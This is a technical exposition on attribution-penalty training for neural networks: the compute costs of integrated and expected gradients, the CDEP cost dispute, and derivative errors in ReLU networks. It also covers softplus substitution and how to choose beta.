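In *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, Liu and Avci (2019) measured the cost of a penalty on integrated gradients. They trained a toxicity classifier on 95,692 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The penalty pushed the attributions of words such as "gay" and "lesbian" towards zero, because a network trained without it treated these words as signs of toxicity. The network was small, with one convolutional layer over sequences of 100 words.

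On one Nvidia V100 GPU, ordinary training took 1 minute. Training with the penalty took 30 minutes with 50 points per integral and 6 minutes with 10 points. It also reached its best performance in later epochs, so the difference in time to a finished model may be larger than these figures.

Each point added a little over half a minute, so the time grew almost in proportion to the number of points. Based on the operation count, training with 50 points should have taken about 100 times as long as ordinary training, but it took less. This is probably because such a small network leaves most of the GPU idle, so the interpolated copies of a batch can run in parallel. A network that already fills the GPU would not have this spare capacity.

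Liu and Avci also omitted part of the derivative. The network represents each word as an embedding, a list of 128 trainable numbers, and the word's attribution is the sum of the attributions of these numbers. They treated the interpolated embeddings as constants, so the penalty changed the convolutional and output layers but not the embeddings. The task loss still updated the embeddings.

They said they made this choice because second derivatives with respect to the embedding matrix are slow to compute and because differentiating the interpolation would break the guarantees of integrated gradients. The second reason is hard to follow, because completeness holds for any parameter values, and differentiating an attribution does not change it.

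Because of this omission, the penalty can shrink a word's attribution only by changing the layers above the embedding, not by moving the embedding closer to the reference. Erion and colleagues later cited this experiment as a case in which integrated gradients took up to 30 times longer even though the gradient reached only part of the network. The numbers originally reported support that description.

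Integrated gradients are more expensive still when the reference itself comes from an optimisation. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, wanted attributions that stay stable when someone changes an image imperceptibly. Their objective, for an image $x$ with label $y$, was

$$\ell(x,y)+\lambda\max_{x'\in N(x,\varepsilon)}\big\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell_y}(x,x')\big\|_1,$$

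where $N(x,\varepsilon)$ is a small neighbourhood of the image and $\mathrm{IG}^{\ell_y}$ attributes the change in the loss between $x$ and $x'$. Each training step has two stages. An attack stage searches for the $x'$ with the largest attributions by repeated gradient steps on the image. The update stage then holds $x'$ fixed and differentiates the attributions with respect to the parameters.

Both stages differentiate integrated gradients, and Chen and colleagues chose the number of points separately for each to save time. One training step needs $Tm_a+m_u$ double backpropagations, where $T$ is the number of attack steps, $m_a$ is the number of points per attack step, and $m_u$ is the number of points in the update. For example, five attack steps of ten points each and an update with 50 points would need 100 double backpropagations.

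They also proved that if the sum approximating the integral has only one term, taken at $x$ itself, and the size of the attribution is measured by a suitable power of its norm, the objective becomes Drucker and Le Cun's penalty on the gradient of the loss. A program that uses fewer points to save time therefore loses accuracy and also moves towards penalizing a different quantity, the slope of the loss at the image.

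The additional computation did not guarantee that training reduced the penalty. On handwritten digits, the ordinary loss was about 1 at the end of training, while the norm of the integrated gradients remained between 10 and 20. Training also became unstable as the networks got deeper. Chen and colleagues suspected the second derivatives, which may be numerically unreliable in deep networks, but also considered that the architectures might be unsuitable. Attributions were still more stable than with ordinary training.

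The multiples are larger for larger networks. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) reports that on ImageNet, expected gradients with 32 references takes about 130 times as much computation time as a penalty that needs a single gradient evaluation.

### The dispute over skin-cancer images

The best-known disagreement about cost concerns a comparison that one group said it could not run. Rieger and colleagues introduced CDEP, a penalty that uses contextual decomposition instead of gradients. During the forward pass, contextual decomposition splits each layer's activations into a part that comes from a chosen group of input features and a part that comes from everything else, so training needs only an ordinary backward pass. They described CDEP as often orders of magnitude faster than recent gradient-based methods.

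Rieger and colleagues ran one of their tests on 21,654 photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign images contained coloured patches and none of the malignant ones did, so a network could learn to treat a patch as a sign of a benign lesion. They started from a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet and trained only its final fully connected layers.

For comparison, they ran the input-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues. Memory limited them to a batch size of 16, and higher learning rates made the loss diverge, so they could not try more settings. The penalised network did worse than one without a penalty. They did not run expected gradients because of its "prohibitively slow training and large memory requirements".

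Erion and colleagues repeated the test with the code published by Rieger's group. They trained the whole VGG-16 rather than only its last layers, on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti. They used four images per batch, the most that CDEP could handle on that GPU, although the two gradient-based methods could have used larger batches. All three penalties slowed training. The two gradient-based methods had nearly identical results. Both processed more batches per second than CDEP and used less memory.

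The difference between the two accounts comes from the frozen layers. Because the early layers never changed, Rieger's group ran them once per image and stored the resulting features with their contextual decomposition. In VGG-16, the convolutional layers account for about 15.3 billion of the 15.5 billion multiplications in a forward pass, so storing the features removes about 99% of that computation.

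A penalty on pixel gradients can't use this shortcut, because the gradient at the frozen boundary changes whenever the last layers change, and the program has to carry it back through all the convolutional layers to reach the pixels. Erion and colleagues also suggested that Rieger's group might have set $k$ too high, which would have slowed expected gradients further, but they did not confirm this.

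Both groups' claims hold in their own settings. Erion and colleagues accept that CDEP is probably faster when the penalty concerns only a few groups of features, only part of the network needs training, and contextual decomposition works with the architecture. The skin-cancer test met all three conditions. Rieger and colleagues found little difference in computation between the methods on Decoy MNIST, and wrote that CDEP's advantage appears when the early layers are frozen.

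It should have been possible to run expected gradients on these images, contrary to the claim that it could not be done. With $k=1$ the method used as much memory as the input-gradient penalty, which Rieger's group trained with 16 images per batch. Erion and colleagues were testing their own method against a competitor, but their explanation rests on an implementation detail that anyone can check in the published code.

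The number of attributions affects the cost as much as the frozen layers do. Contextual decomposition needs a separate forward pass for every group of features, so a penalty on each pixel of a 28-by-28 image would take 784 forward passes, whereas a gradient takes one backward pass. This makes CDEP impractical for penalizing the difference between neighbouring pixels, as Erion and colleagues did, but well suited to penalizing one patch per image.

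### Transformers and current software

All of these timings are for convolutional networks and date from 2019 to 2021. Transformers have a somewhat higher ratio because their attention layers multiply activations by other activations.

For a weight matrix times an activation, an ordinary training step takes three products of that size: one in the forward pass, one to send the signal back, and one to form the weight's derivative. An input-gradient penalty raises this to six. For a product of two activations, ordinary training also takes three products, one forward and two backward, but the penalty raises this to nine. The six extra products come from the second backward pass, where differentiating the two backward products takes four and differentiating the original product takes two. A transformer therefore trains between two and three times slower with the penalty, and the slowdown rises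 towards three for long texts, where attention accounts for more of the arithmetic.

Attention creates a larger problem for memory. In a plain implementation, each attention head stores a table with one entry for every pair of tokens (words or word fragments) in the text. For a 4,096-token text and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads each, these tables take up about 34 GB in 16-bit numbers. Ordinary training avoids storing them by using fused attention kernels, single routines that compute the attention layer's output directly and have a hand-written backward pass. Double backpropagation needs the derivative of that backward pass, which a library may not provide.

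PyTorch 2.0, released in 2023, introduced fused attention and a compiler, `torch.compile`. Early releases raised an error when a program tried to differentiate twice through the fused kernels or a compiled model. Users could avoid the error by selecting the plain attention implementation and leaving the model uncompiled, but this brings back the large tables. In JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, a program obtains second derivatives by applying the gradient function twice. This also works through an operation with a custom backward rule if the rule itself consists of differentiable operations.

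Checkpointing can reduce memory use in exchange for more arithmetic, by discarding activations in the forward pass and recomputing them in the backward pass. PyTorch's older, "reentrant" version of checkpointing does not work with `torch.autograd.grad`, the function that produces the input gradient, so an attribution penalty needs the non-reentrant version. Support for these features changes between releases, so the simplest test is to run double backpropagation on one small batch and compare a few weight derivatives with the effect on the loss of changing those weights slightly.

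Mixed precision, which uses 16-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic, can give a wrong penalty without an error message. Small gradients would round to zero in this format, so programs commonly multiply the loss by a large factor, such as 65,536, before the backward pass. If a program scales the score this way before computing the input gradient, it has to divide the gradient by the same factor before squaring it. Otherwise the penalty is multiplied by the square of the factor, which is about 4.3 billion for 65,536.

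## What is lost when the network is built from ReLUs?

An attribution penalty can train a ReLU network. The network's second derivative with respect to the input is zero almost everywhere, but training uses the mixed second derivative with respect to the input and the parameters, which is generally nonzero. A ReLU network does lose the gating term, the part of the penalty's parameter gradient that describes how parameters switch units on and off. As a result, some parameters receive no gradient from the penalty, and the derivative of an integrated-gradients penalty is wrong on average.

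### Flat pieces with adjustable slopes

A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into regions with flat faces. Within one region every unit stays on or stays off, so a raw score is a linear function of the input plus a constant:

$$s(x)=A\,x+c,\qquad A=w^\top D_LW_L\cdots D_1W_1 .$$

The input gradient $A$ is constant within the region, so the second derivative with respect to $x$ is zero. But $A$ is a product of weights, so changing a weight changes it. In the earlier example $f=v\cdot\max(0,wx)$, with $v=2$ and $w=3$, raising $w$ to 4 increases the slope of the output line from 6 to 8 without adding any curvature. An attribution penalty trains the network by changing the slopes of these linear pieces.

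The zero input curvature does cause trouble when a program tests how stable an explanation is by searching for a small change to the image that alters the input gradient. The search needs the derivative of the input gradient with respect to the image, which is zero for a raw score.

These statements hold only for networks built entirely from piecewise linear operations, such as ReLUs, convolutions and max-pooling. A transformer's attention and normalisation layers add curvature, as does the softmax, even if the transformer uses ReLUs elsewhere.

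### Parameters that receive no gradient

The slope $A$ contains no biases, because they affect only the constant $c$ and the positions of the kinks. A penalty on the input gradient of a raw score therefore gives every bias a gradient of zero, so zeros there do not necessarily indicate a bug.

Layers before the point where the program takes the attribution receive nothing either. For a penalty on a concept direction $v$ inside the network, call the layers that produce the activations $z$ the encoder and the remaining layers, $s$, the readout. As Fel and colleagues point out, the attribution $\langle\nabla s(z),v\rangle$ depends on $z$ only through the gates, so the encoder gets no gradient. Gradient times input does reach the encoder, through its factor $\langle z,v\rangle$, and the derivative of that penalty with respect to the activations is

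$$\nabla_z\,\tfrac12\big(\langle\nabla s(z),v\rangle\langle z,v\rangle\big)^2=\langle\nabla s(z),v\rangle^2\,\langle z,v\rangle\;v .$$

The two-unit network from the section on double backpropagation can serve as a readout, with $z=(1,2)$ and $v=(0,1)$. The gradient along $v$ is 0.5 and $\langle z,v\rangle$ is 2, so gradient times input is 1. Penalizing gradient times input gives the encoder a gradient of $(0,0.5)$, which lowers the activation along $v$. Penalizing the plain gradient gives the encoder $(0,0)$. Readout biases get no gradient under either penalty. Nothing before the network's input gets one either, because pixel values do not depend on the parameters.

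This matters when fine-tuning only part of a network. If the readout is frozen and only the encoder is trained, a gradient penalty adds nothing to the updates. Its logged value can still change because the task loss moves activations across kinks, which can make the penalty appear to work.

Even when the whole network trains, the two penalties can lead to different models. In experiments on land birds and water birds, Fel and colleagues tracked the average activations for each combination of bird and background. With the gradient penalty, the averages for land and water backgrounds moved but stayed apart, so a separate classifier could still read the background from the activations. With gradient times input and a concept direction recomputed regularly during training, the averages for the two backgrounds merged within each class of bird, and the encoder had largely stopped representing the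 background.

The readout in these experiments used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, so the gradient penalty could also send some gradient to the encoder through the gating term. The results fit the ReLU derivation but do not test it directly. Fel and colleagues also describe a way to choose between the two outcomes. If the program holds the factor $\langle z,v\rangle$ constant during differentiation, the penalty in a ReLU network changes only the readout, as the gradient penalty does, but puts more weight on examples where the concept is strongly active.

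Whether the missing encoder gradient is a defect therefore depends on what the penalty is for. Someone who wants a model to ignore the background, but also wants to check later whether the model still represents it, may prefer a penalty that doesn't update the encoder.

### A penalty with jumps

The kinks also make the penalty a discontinuous function of the parameters. Etmann analysed this for ReLUs and for leaky ReLUs, which have a small positive slope instead of zero for negative inputs. For a fixed input, the gradient of a raw score changes linearly with any single weight, and does not change with a bias, until some unit reaches its kink. There the unit's slope changes abruptly (between 0 and 1 for a ReLU), so the input gradient jumps, and the penalty jumps with it. An ordinary training loss does not jump, because the output of a ReLU is continuous at its kink.

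Etmann trained a small network, with hidden layers of 8 and 5 units, to reproduce a sine curve from 1,500 points. He then varied one weight and one bias in the second hidden layer and recomputed the input gradient at a single point. The gradient was piecewise linear in the weight and piecewise constant in the bias, with jumps in both. The derivative of the squared input gradient with respect to the bias was zero throughout.

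Such jumps could make gradient descent unstable, because the derivative at one point gives no information about a jump just ahead. Etmann thought this did little harm in practice, because training averages the penalty over a batch. Each example has its jumps at different parameter values, so each jump is a small part of the average. His plots for a batch of 256 points still showed jumps, but the jumps were so close together that the surface looked almost smooth. He thought this explained why derivative penalties work in ReLU networks.

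Etmann trained the network on the ordinary squared loss and examined the penalty afterwards, so he did not show how training with the penalty behaves. A smoother surface also does not guarantee a correct derivative, even for a single unit.

Let $f=\max(0,wx+b)$ with $w=1$ and $b=0.5$, and let the inputs be spread evenly between $-1$ and 1. The unit is on for $x>-0.5$, which is three quarters of the inputs. The penalty $\tfrac12(\partial f/\partial x)^2$ is $\tfrac12w^2$ for those inputs and zero for the rest. As long as $b$ is smaller in size than $w$, the average penalty is

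$$\tfrac12w^2\cdot\tfrac12\Big(1+\frac bw\Big)=\frac{w^2+wb}{4},$$

or 0.375. Its derivatives are 0.625 for $w$ and 0.25 for $b$. Double backpropagation instead averages the derivatives of the individual examples, which gives 0.75 for $w$ and 0 for $b$.

A larger batch does not close this gap. With 256 examples, the average penalty falls in steps of about 0.002 as $b$ decreases. A batch ten times larger makes the steps ten times smaller, and the staircase approaches a smooth slope of 0.25. But the penalty is still flat between steps, so backpropagation still computes a gradient of zero with respect to $b$.

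In this example the error does little harm. One gradient descent step of size 0.1 on the penalty lowers it from 0.375 to 0.330 with the computed derivatives and to 0.331 with the exact ones. The computed step lowers the weight slightly more than the exact step does and leaves the bias unchanged.

The error affects where training settles. No function of $w$ and $b$ has the computed derivatives as its gradient, because the derivative for $w$ changes with $b$ while the derivative for $b$ is always zero. Training therefore does not exactly minimise the task loss plus the average penalty. Given the weights, the biases settle where the task loss alone would put them. Successful applications show that training on the computed derivatives is still useful.

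### Integrated gradients and the moving kink

The error is more serious for integrated gradients, because the attribution is itself an average of input gradients and those gradients jump along the path. The simplest case has one input and one unit:

$$f(x)=\max(0,wx-b),\qquad w=1,\quad b=0.5,\quad x=1,$$

with reference 0. Here $b$ is a threshold, so the unit is off at the reference and on at the input. By completeness, the attribution equals the change in the output, $wx-b=0.5$. Its derivatives are therefore 1 for $w$ and $-1$ for $b$.

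A program computes the same attribution by sampling positions $\alpha$ along the line from 0 to 1. The input gradient is $w$ where $\alpha$ is greater than 0.5 and zero elsewhere, so the average is 0.5, which is correct. The program then differentiates each sample. The derivative with respect to $w$ is 1 for samples above the kink and 0 for samples below it, so it averages 0.5. The derivative with respect to $b$ is 0 for every sample.

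The missing part comes from the movement of the kink. The unit switches on at $\alpha^*=b/(wx)$, and the attribution is

$$\mathrm{IG}=x\int_{\alpha^*}^{1}w\,d\alpha=wx\,(1-\alpha^*).$$

Raising $b$ by 0.01 moves $\alpha^*$ from 0.50 to 0.51, which shortens the part of the line where the gradient is nonzero and lowers the attribution by 0.01. The gradients at the sampled points don't reflect this change, because each is still either 0 or 1.

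| Derivative of the attribution | For $w$ | For $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | −1 |
| Average over sampled points | 0.5 | 0 |
| Contribution of the moving kink | 0.5 | −1 |

More samples do not help. With ten evenly spaced points at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, the estimated attribution is 0.5 for every $b$ between 0.45 and 0.55, and drops to 0.4 when $b$ passes 0.55. With 1,000 points the steps are 0.001 high, but the derivative between them is still zero.

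The usual check on a derivative, changing a parameter slightly and recomputing the result, can also miss the problem. If the program reuses the same sample points and the change is small, the estimated attribution does not change, which agrees with the incorrect derivative. The check reveals the slope of $-1$ only when the parameter change is large compared with the distance between sample points.

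In a larger network, the line from the reference to the input crosses many kinks. If crossing $c$ is at position $\alpha_c$ and the input gradient for feature $i$ jumps there by $\Delta_c g_i$, the part that sampling omits is

$$-(x_i-x_i')\sum_c \Delta_c g_i\,\frac{\partial\alpha_c}{\partial\theta_j}.$$

The error disappears if no unit switches on the line between the reference and the input. This always holds for a ReLU network without biases when the reference is zero, because multiplying the input by a positive number leaves every gate unchanged. Otherwise the size of the error depends on how many kinks the line crosses, how much the gradient jumps at each one, and how far the kinks move when the parameters change.

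Expected gradients with a raw score have the same error, because they average over references as well as positions but still leave out any movement of the kinks. Using one sample per training step, as Erion and colleagues did, lets the noise average out over many steps, but it does not remove the error in a ReLU network because the average itself is wrong.

By completeness, the attributions sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, so their exact derivatives must sum to the derivative of $f(x)-f(x')$, which ordinary backpropagation computes correctly. The difference between this derivative and the sum from double backpropagation is the total error. For a bias in a ReLU network, the double-backpropagation sum is always zero, while the ordinary derivative usually is not. Errors on individual features can cancel in the total and go undetected.

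### Can the wrong derivative give a better model?

As in the earlier tanh example, the exact derivative can lower the penalty in a way that its designer did not want. Consider a unit with two inputs,

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\max(0,\;a\,x_1+2x_2-0.8),\qquad a=-1,$$

at $x=(1,1)$ with reference $(0,0)$, where feature 1 is forbidden. The unit switches on at 80% of the way along the line. Feature 1 has a gradient of $-1$ over the remaining 20%, so its attribution is $-0.2$ and the penalty $\tfrac12\mathrm{IG}_1^2$ is 0.02.

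The derivative of the attribution with respect to $a$ is 0.2 by sampling and $-0.6$ exactly, so the two derivatives move $a$ in opposite directions under gradient descent. The exact derivative makes $a$ more negative. At $a=-1.1$ the penalty is about 0.007, and at $a=-1.2$ the unit no longer switches on before the line ends, so the penalty is zero. The weight on the forbidden feature has grown in magnitude, and the unit has stopped responding to this example.

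With the sampled derivative, $a$ moves towards zero. The penalty first rises, to 0.030 at $a=-0.9$ and about 0.037 at $a=-0.74$, then falls to zero at $a=0$. The unit then ignores the forbidden feature, which was the purpose of the penalty.

The sampled derivative does better here because it contains only path terms, so nothing in it pushes units to switch off. This small example has no task loss, which would often resist switching off a useful unit, so it does not show which derivative works better in a real network. It does show that a rising penalty during training doesn't prove that the method is failing, and that a falling penalty doesn't prove that the network has stopped relying on a feature.

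### The same error in another field

Statisticians and programming-language researchers met this problem in variational inference, which approximates a complicated probability distribution by the closest member of a simpler family. The usual method, the reparameterisation trick, writes a random sample as a smooth function of the parameters and some fixed noise, then differentiates inside the average over samples. This requires a smooth distribution, but distributions defined by programs with if-statements can have jumps.

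Lee, Yu and Yang (2018), in *Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models*, proved that the exact gradient then has two parts, the average that the usual method computes and an integral over the boundaries between the smooth regions. They explained that the integral matters, even though the boundaries have zero volume and a random sample almost never falls on one, because the boundaries move when the parameters change. Differentiating the average is therefore not the same as averaging the derivatives.

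Their counterexample has a single random variable $z$ whose prior is a standard normal distribution. The observation is normally distributed around 5 if $z$ is positive and around $-2$ otherwise, and its observed value is 0. The approximation is a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and variance 1. The exact gradient of the objective and the usual estimate are

$$-\theta-\frac{10.5}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-\theta^2/2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\theta .$$

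At $\theta=0$, the exact gradient is about $-4.2$, but the usual estimate is zero. Training on the estimate would settle at $\theta=0$, while the best value is about $-1.45$.

Lee and colleagues' argument applies directly to attributions, although they did not discuss them. The random position $\alpha$ corresponds to the noise, the pieces of the ReLU network to the smooth regions, and the moving kinks to the boundaries. The argument also explains why ordinary ReLU training does not have this problem, since the training loss has the same value on both sides of a kink and the boundary contributions therefore cancel. They do not cancel for the input gradient, which has different values on the two sides.

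Drawing additional samples on the boundaries themselves corrects the error. This adds only a linear amount of computation for a large class of programs, in which each if-statement has one flat boundary. In a neural network, each ReLU acts as an if-statement, and an image classifier such as VGG-16 has millions of them. Correcting attributions would require finding every place where the line crosses a kink and computing the jump there, which would be hard in large networks.

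### Giving a ReLU a second derivative

Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian Component Explains Mysteries in Sharpness Regularization*, tested the effect of the missing second derivative in large networks. They penalized the size of the loss gradient with respect to the parameters. Like an attribution penalty, this requires a derivative of a derivative in the update, and that term includes the activation's second derivative. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 300 epochs and a WideResNet 28-10 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

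Without the penalty, ReLU and GELU networks both reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet. Strengthening the penalty up to 0.1 raised the accuracy of GELU networks, while the accuracy of ReLU networks fell over a similar range. All results are averages over five runs.

ReLU and GELU differ in more than their second derivatives, so Dauphin and colleagues changed only the derivative rules in the software. They gave the "augmented ReLU" the ordinary ReLU output and slope, but replaced its second derivative with a bell-shaped curve centred on the kink:

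$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-\beta^2h^2/2}.$$

The area under this curve is 1 for every $\beta$, which matches the total change in a ReLU's slope from 0 to 1. The "diminished GELU" kept the GELU's usual output and slope, but its second derivative was set to zero. This did not change the networks' predictions for given weights or their training without the penalty.

The augmented ReLU did better than the plain ReLU and nearly matched GELU, while the diminished GELU did about as poorly as ReLU. This is good evidence that the second derivative caused the difference, because the experiment both added it to ReLU and removed it from GELU.

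The result may not fully carry over to attributions. Dauphin and colleagues measured test accuracy, not which features the networks used. In their penalty, the part that contains the activation's second derivative is also multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, so it shrinks as the network fits the training data. The corresponding part of a penalty on the gradient of a raw score does not shrink in this way. The same swap is easy to make in an attribution penalty, since it changes one backward rule.

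Dauphin and colleagues also trained with a family of GELUs that approach the ReLU as $\beta$ grows, which concentrates the second derivative near the kink. Accuracy with the penalty fell as $\beta$ increased, and at large $\beta$ it was worse than with a plain ReLU. They attribute the drop to noise in the estimate, since few units are close enough to the kink to contribute and the values they contribute are very large.

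The moving-kink example shows the same trade-off. The table gives results for the one-unit network with the bell-shaped second derivative, where the exact derivative of the attribution with respect to $b$ is $-1$. The spread is the standard deviation of the derivative from a single random position.

| $\beta$ | Average derivative for $b$ | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ReLU | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.38 | 0.01 |
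| 10 | −1.00 | 1.35 |
| 100 | −1.00 | 5.2 |

A wide curve gives a steady estimate that is too small, because much of its area lies beyond the ends of the line. A narrow curve gives the right average, but at $\beta=100$ a sample at the kink gives about $-40$ and roughly 94% of positions give almost zero. With one sample per training step, the noise could be as much of a problem as the original error. Replacing the ReLU itself with a smooth function also supplies a second derivative, but it changes the network's output.

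## What changes when ReLU is replaced by softplus or another smooth function?

Softplus is a smooth version of the ReLU. A softplus network has a second derivative everywhere, so the gating term returns to the penalty's parameter gradient and the biases receive a gradient again. But a softplus network and a ReLU network with the same weights compute different functions and have different attributions. A penalty computed with softplus constrains the softplus network's attributions, though the ReLU network may be the one that later makes the predictions.

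### Softplus and its derivatives

Softplus and its first two derivatives are

$$\sigma_\beta(h)=\frac1\beta\log(1+e^{\beta h}),\qquad \sigma_\beta'(h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta h}},\qquad \sigma_\beta''(h)=\beta\,\sigma_\beta'(h)\,\big(1-\sigma_\beta'(h)\big).$$

The slope, which is the unit's gate, rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at $h=0$. It never reaches 0, so no unit is ever completely off. The second derivative is a bump centred on $h=0$ with height $\beta/4$, and the area under it is 1 for every $\beta$.

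The parameter $\beta$ sets how sharply softplus bends. As $\beta$ grows, the bump becomes taller and narrower and softplus approaches the ReLU. The gap between them is largest at zero, where softplus is higher by $\log(2)/\beta$, or 0.69 for $\beta=1$ and 0.07 for $\beta=10$.

The two-unit network from the section on double backpropagation shows how replacing ReLU with a smooth function affects an attribution. Its units have inputs 2 and $-1$, and the penalty is $\tfrac12\varphi^2$, where $\varphi$ is the attribution to the forbidden feature 2.

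| | ReLU | Softplus, $\beta=1$ | Softplus, $\beta=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate of unit 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Gate of unit 2 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.00005 |
| Attribution $\varphi$ | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Penalty | 0.125 | 0.015 | 0.125 |
| Penalty's derivative for $W_1$ | (0, 0.5) | (0.009, 0.169) | (0, 0.5) |
| Penalty's derivative for $W_2$ | (0, 0) | (−0.034, −0.021) | (−0.0002, −0.0004) |
| Penalty's derivative for $b_2$ | 0 | −0.034 | −0.0002 |

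At $\beta=1$, the unit that was inactive in the ReLU network contributes to the attribution. Its weight on feature 2 is $-1$, so it contributes $-0.27$, which cancels more than half of unit 1's contribution of 0.44. The penalty is about eight times smaller than in the ReLU network with the same weights.

The derivatives for unit 2 come mostly from the gating term. Gradient descent raises the unit's bias, which opens its gate further and cancels more of unit 1's share. At $\beta=10$ the gating term almost vanishes because neither unit's input is close enough to zero, so the network trains almost as if it had ReLUs.

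### Where the substitution came from

Researchers first used softplus this way to attack explanations. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched, in up to 300 small steps, for tiny changes to an image that leave the predicted class alone but move the attribution to other pixels. The derivative that guides each step is zero for a raw score in a ReLU network, so they computed the steps with softplus. The altered images still worked as attacks on the original ReLU network.

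Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, used the same substitution to make an explanation match a chosen target. In one example, a picture of a dog received the explanation of a picture of a cat. They attacked a pretrained VGG-16 with 100 ImageNet images for each of six explanation methods, then checked the results on the ReLU network. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the outputs was about 0.001.

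They then used softplus as a defence. They proved that the change in a softplus network's normalised gradient between two nearby images with the same output is at most proportional to $\beta$, and proposed computing the explanation with a small $\beta$, around 1, while still using the ReLU network for predictions.

They also showed that, for a network with one layer, the softplus gradient equals the ReLU gradient averaged over random noise. The gate of 0.27 for unit 2 can be read as the probability that noise of a particular shape raises the unit's input from $-1$ to above zero. A softplus penalty therefore takes some account of units that a small change to the input would switch on, which a ReLU penalty ignores. The equality is exact only for one layer, but the softplus and noise-averaged ReLU explanations also looked similar in deeper networks.

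Replacing ReLU with a smooth function was originally a remedy for a more severe problem than the one that arises with attribution penalties, because the gradient of a penalty still includes the path terms in a ReLU network.

### Three ways to use softplus in training

A training program can put softplus in different places. The table shows which activation each part of the process uses.

| Practice | Task loss | Penalty | Predictions after training |
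|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus throughout | Softplus | Softplus | Softplus |
| Softplus for the attribution only | ReLU | Softplus | ReLU |
| Softplus in training, ReLU afterwards | Softplus | Softplus | ReLU |

Of these practices, only **softplus throughout** has a penalty that constrains the deployed network's attributions. *Variational Laplace for Bayesian neural networks* (2021) penalises the loss gradient with respect to the parameters, and uses softplus throughout because gradient descent cannot use the ReLU's second derivative.

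In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) trained 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 using softplus throughout, with four values of $\beta$ and five strengths of weight decay. Smaller values of $\beta$ gave explanations that changed less under random noise. Accuracy was comparable at $\beta=5$ and $\beta=10$ and slightly lower when $\beta$ was below 5.

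They also penalised the Hessian of the score with respect to the image, which measures how fast the input gradient changes around that image. Computing the full Hessian would take one backward pass per pixel, so they estimated its size from random directions. Each direction takes two backward passes, and training on the result takes a third. They could apply this penalty only to softplus networks, since the Hessian is zero in a ReLU network.

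Combining weight decay, $\beta=10$ and the Hessian penalty raised the correlation between the explanations of a clean and a noisy image from 0.32 to 0.73 for input gradients and from 0.53 to 0.82 for integrated gradients. These correlations measure how stable an explanation is, and a network that relies on the background can still have a stable explanation.

**Using softplus only for the attribution** leaves the ReLU network's predictions unchanged. The program runs a second, softplus version of the network with the same weights and applies the penalty to its attributions. This needs an additional forward pass, which raises the compute from about two ordinary training steps to about three. The penalty constrains the softplus network, which is not used for predictions.

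Zennit has a variant that takes less compute, which keeps the ReLU's output and replaces only its slope with that of softplus. Its documentation recommends $\beta=10$. In a deep network, the resulting attribution is not the exact gradient of either the ReLU or the softplus network. Zennit changes the slopes through hooks, functions that PyTorch calls during the backward pass. PyTorch also calls them during the second backward pass, so the second derivative will be wrong unless the programmer disables them first.

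Switching from softplus to ReLU after training may change the network's accuracy as well as its attributions, because the task loss was also computed with softplus.

In the two-unit example, if the weight from feature 2 to unit 1 falls from 0.5 to about 0.32 and nothing else changes, the softplus attribution to the forbidden feature at $\beta=1$ is zero, because the contributions of unit 1 (0.27) and unit 2 ($-0.27$) cancel. The penalty is then at its minimum, but the ReLU network with the same weights has an attribution of 0.32 to that feature.

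Replacing ReLU with softplus after training is safe only if $\beta$ is large enough. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) makes this replacement without retraining to measure how pairs of features interact, relying on earlier proofs that the outputs and attributions change very little when $\beta$ is large enough. A later experiment with a ResNet-50 showed that they can change a great deal when $\beta$ is small.

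### Choosing beta

The ReLU unit $f(x)=\max(0,wx-b)$ has a kink at $x=b/w$, which moves when $b$ changes. With $w=1$, $b=0.5$, $x=1$ and a reference of 0, the exact derivative of its integrated-gradients attribution with respect to $b$ is $-1$, but double backpropagation gives 0.

With softplus, a sample at position $\alpha$ on the line gives the derivative $-\sigma_\beta''(\alpha-0.5)$. The average over all positions is

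$$-\int_0^1\sigma_\beta''(\alpha-0.5)\,d\alpha=-\big(\sigma_\beta'(0.5)-\sigma_\beta'(-0.5)\big)=-\tanh(\beta/4).$$

This is the exact derivative for the softplus network. It approaches the ReLU network's value of $-1$ as $\beta$ grows. The noise in a single sample grows too. Writing $u$ for the slope, so that $\sigma_\beta''=\beta u(1-u)$, the average squared sample is

$$\int_0^1\sigma_\beta''(\alpha-0.5)^2\,d\alpha\approx\beta\int_0^1u(1-u)\,du=\frac\beta6 .$$

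The variance is this number minus the squared average. The last column of the table shows the attribution itself when the threshold $b$ is 0.8 instead of 0.5, which is a clearer test of whether softplus changes the function. (At 0.5 the kink is exactly in the middle of the line, and the attribution happens to be 0.5 for every $\beta$.)

| | Average derivative for $b$ | Variance of one sample | Attribution with $b=0.8$ |
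|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, double backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Softplus, $\beta=1$ | −0.24 | 0.00002 | 0.43 |
| Softplus, $\beta=5$ | −0.85 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Softplus, $\beta=10$ | −0.99 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Softplus, $\beta=100$ | −1.00 | 15.7 | 0.20 |

At $\beta=1$ the samples hardly vary, but they come from a different function, whose attribution at $b=0.8$ is more than twice the ReLU network's. At $\beta=100$ the function is almost exactly the ReLU, but most samples are close to zero and a few are very large, as with the narrow bell-shaped curve in the augmented ReLU. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 would take about 70 samples at $\beta=10$ and nearly 1,600 at $\beta=100$.

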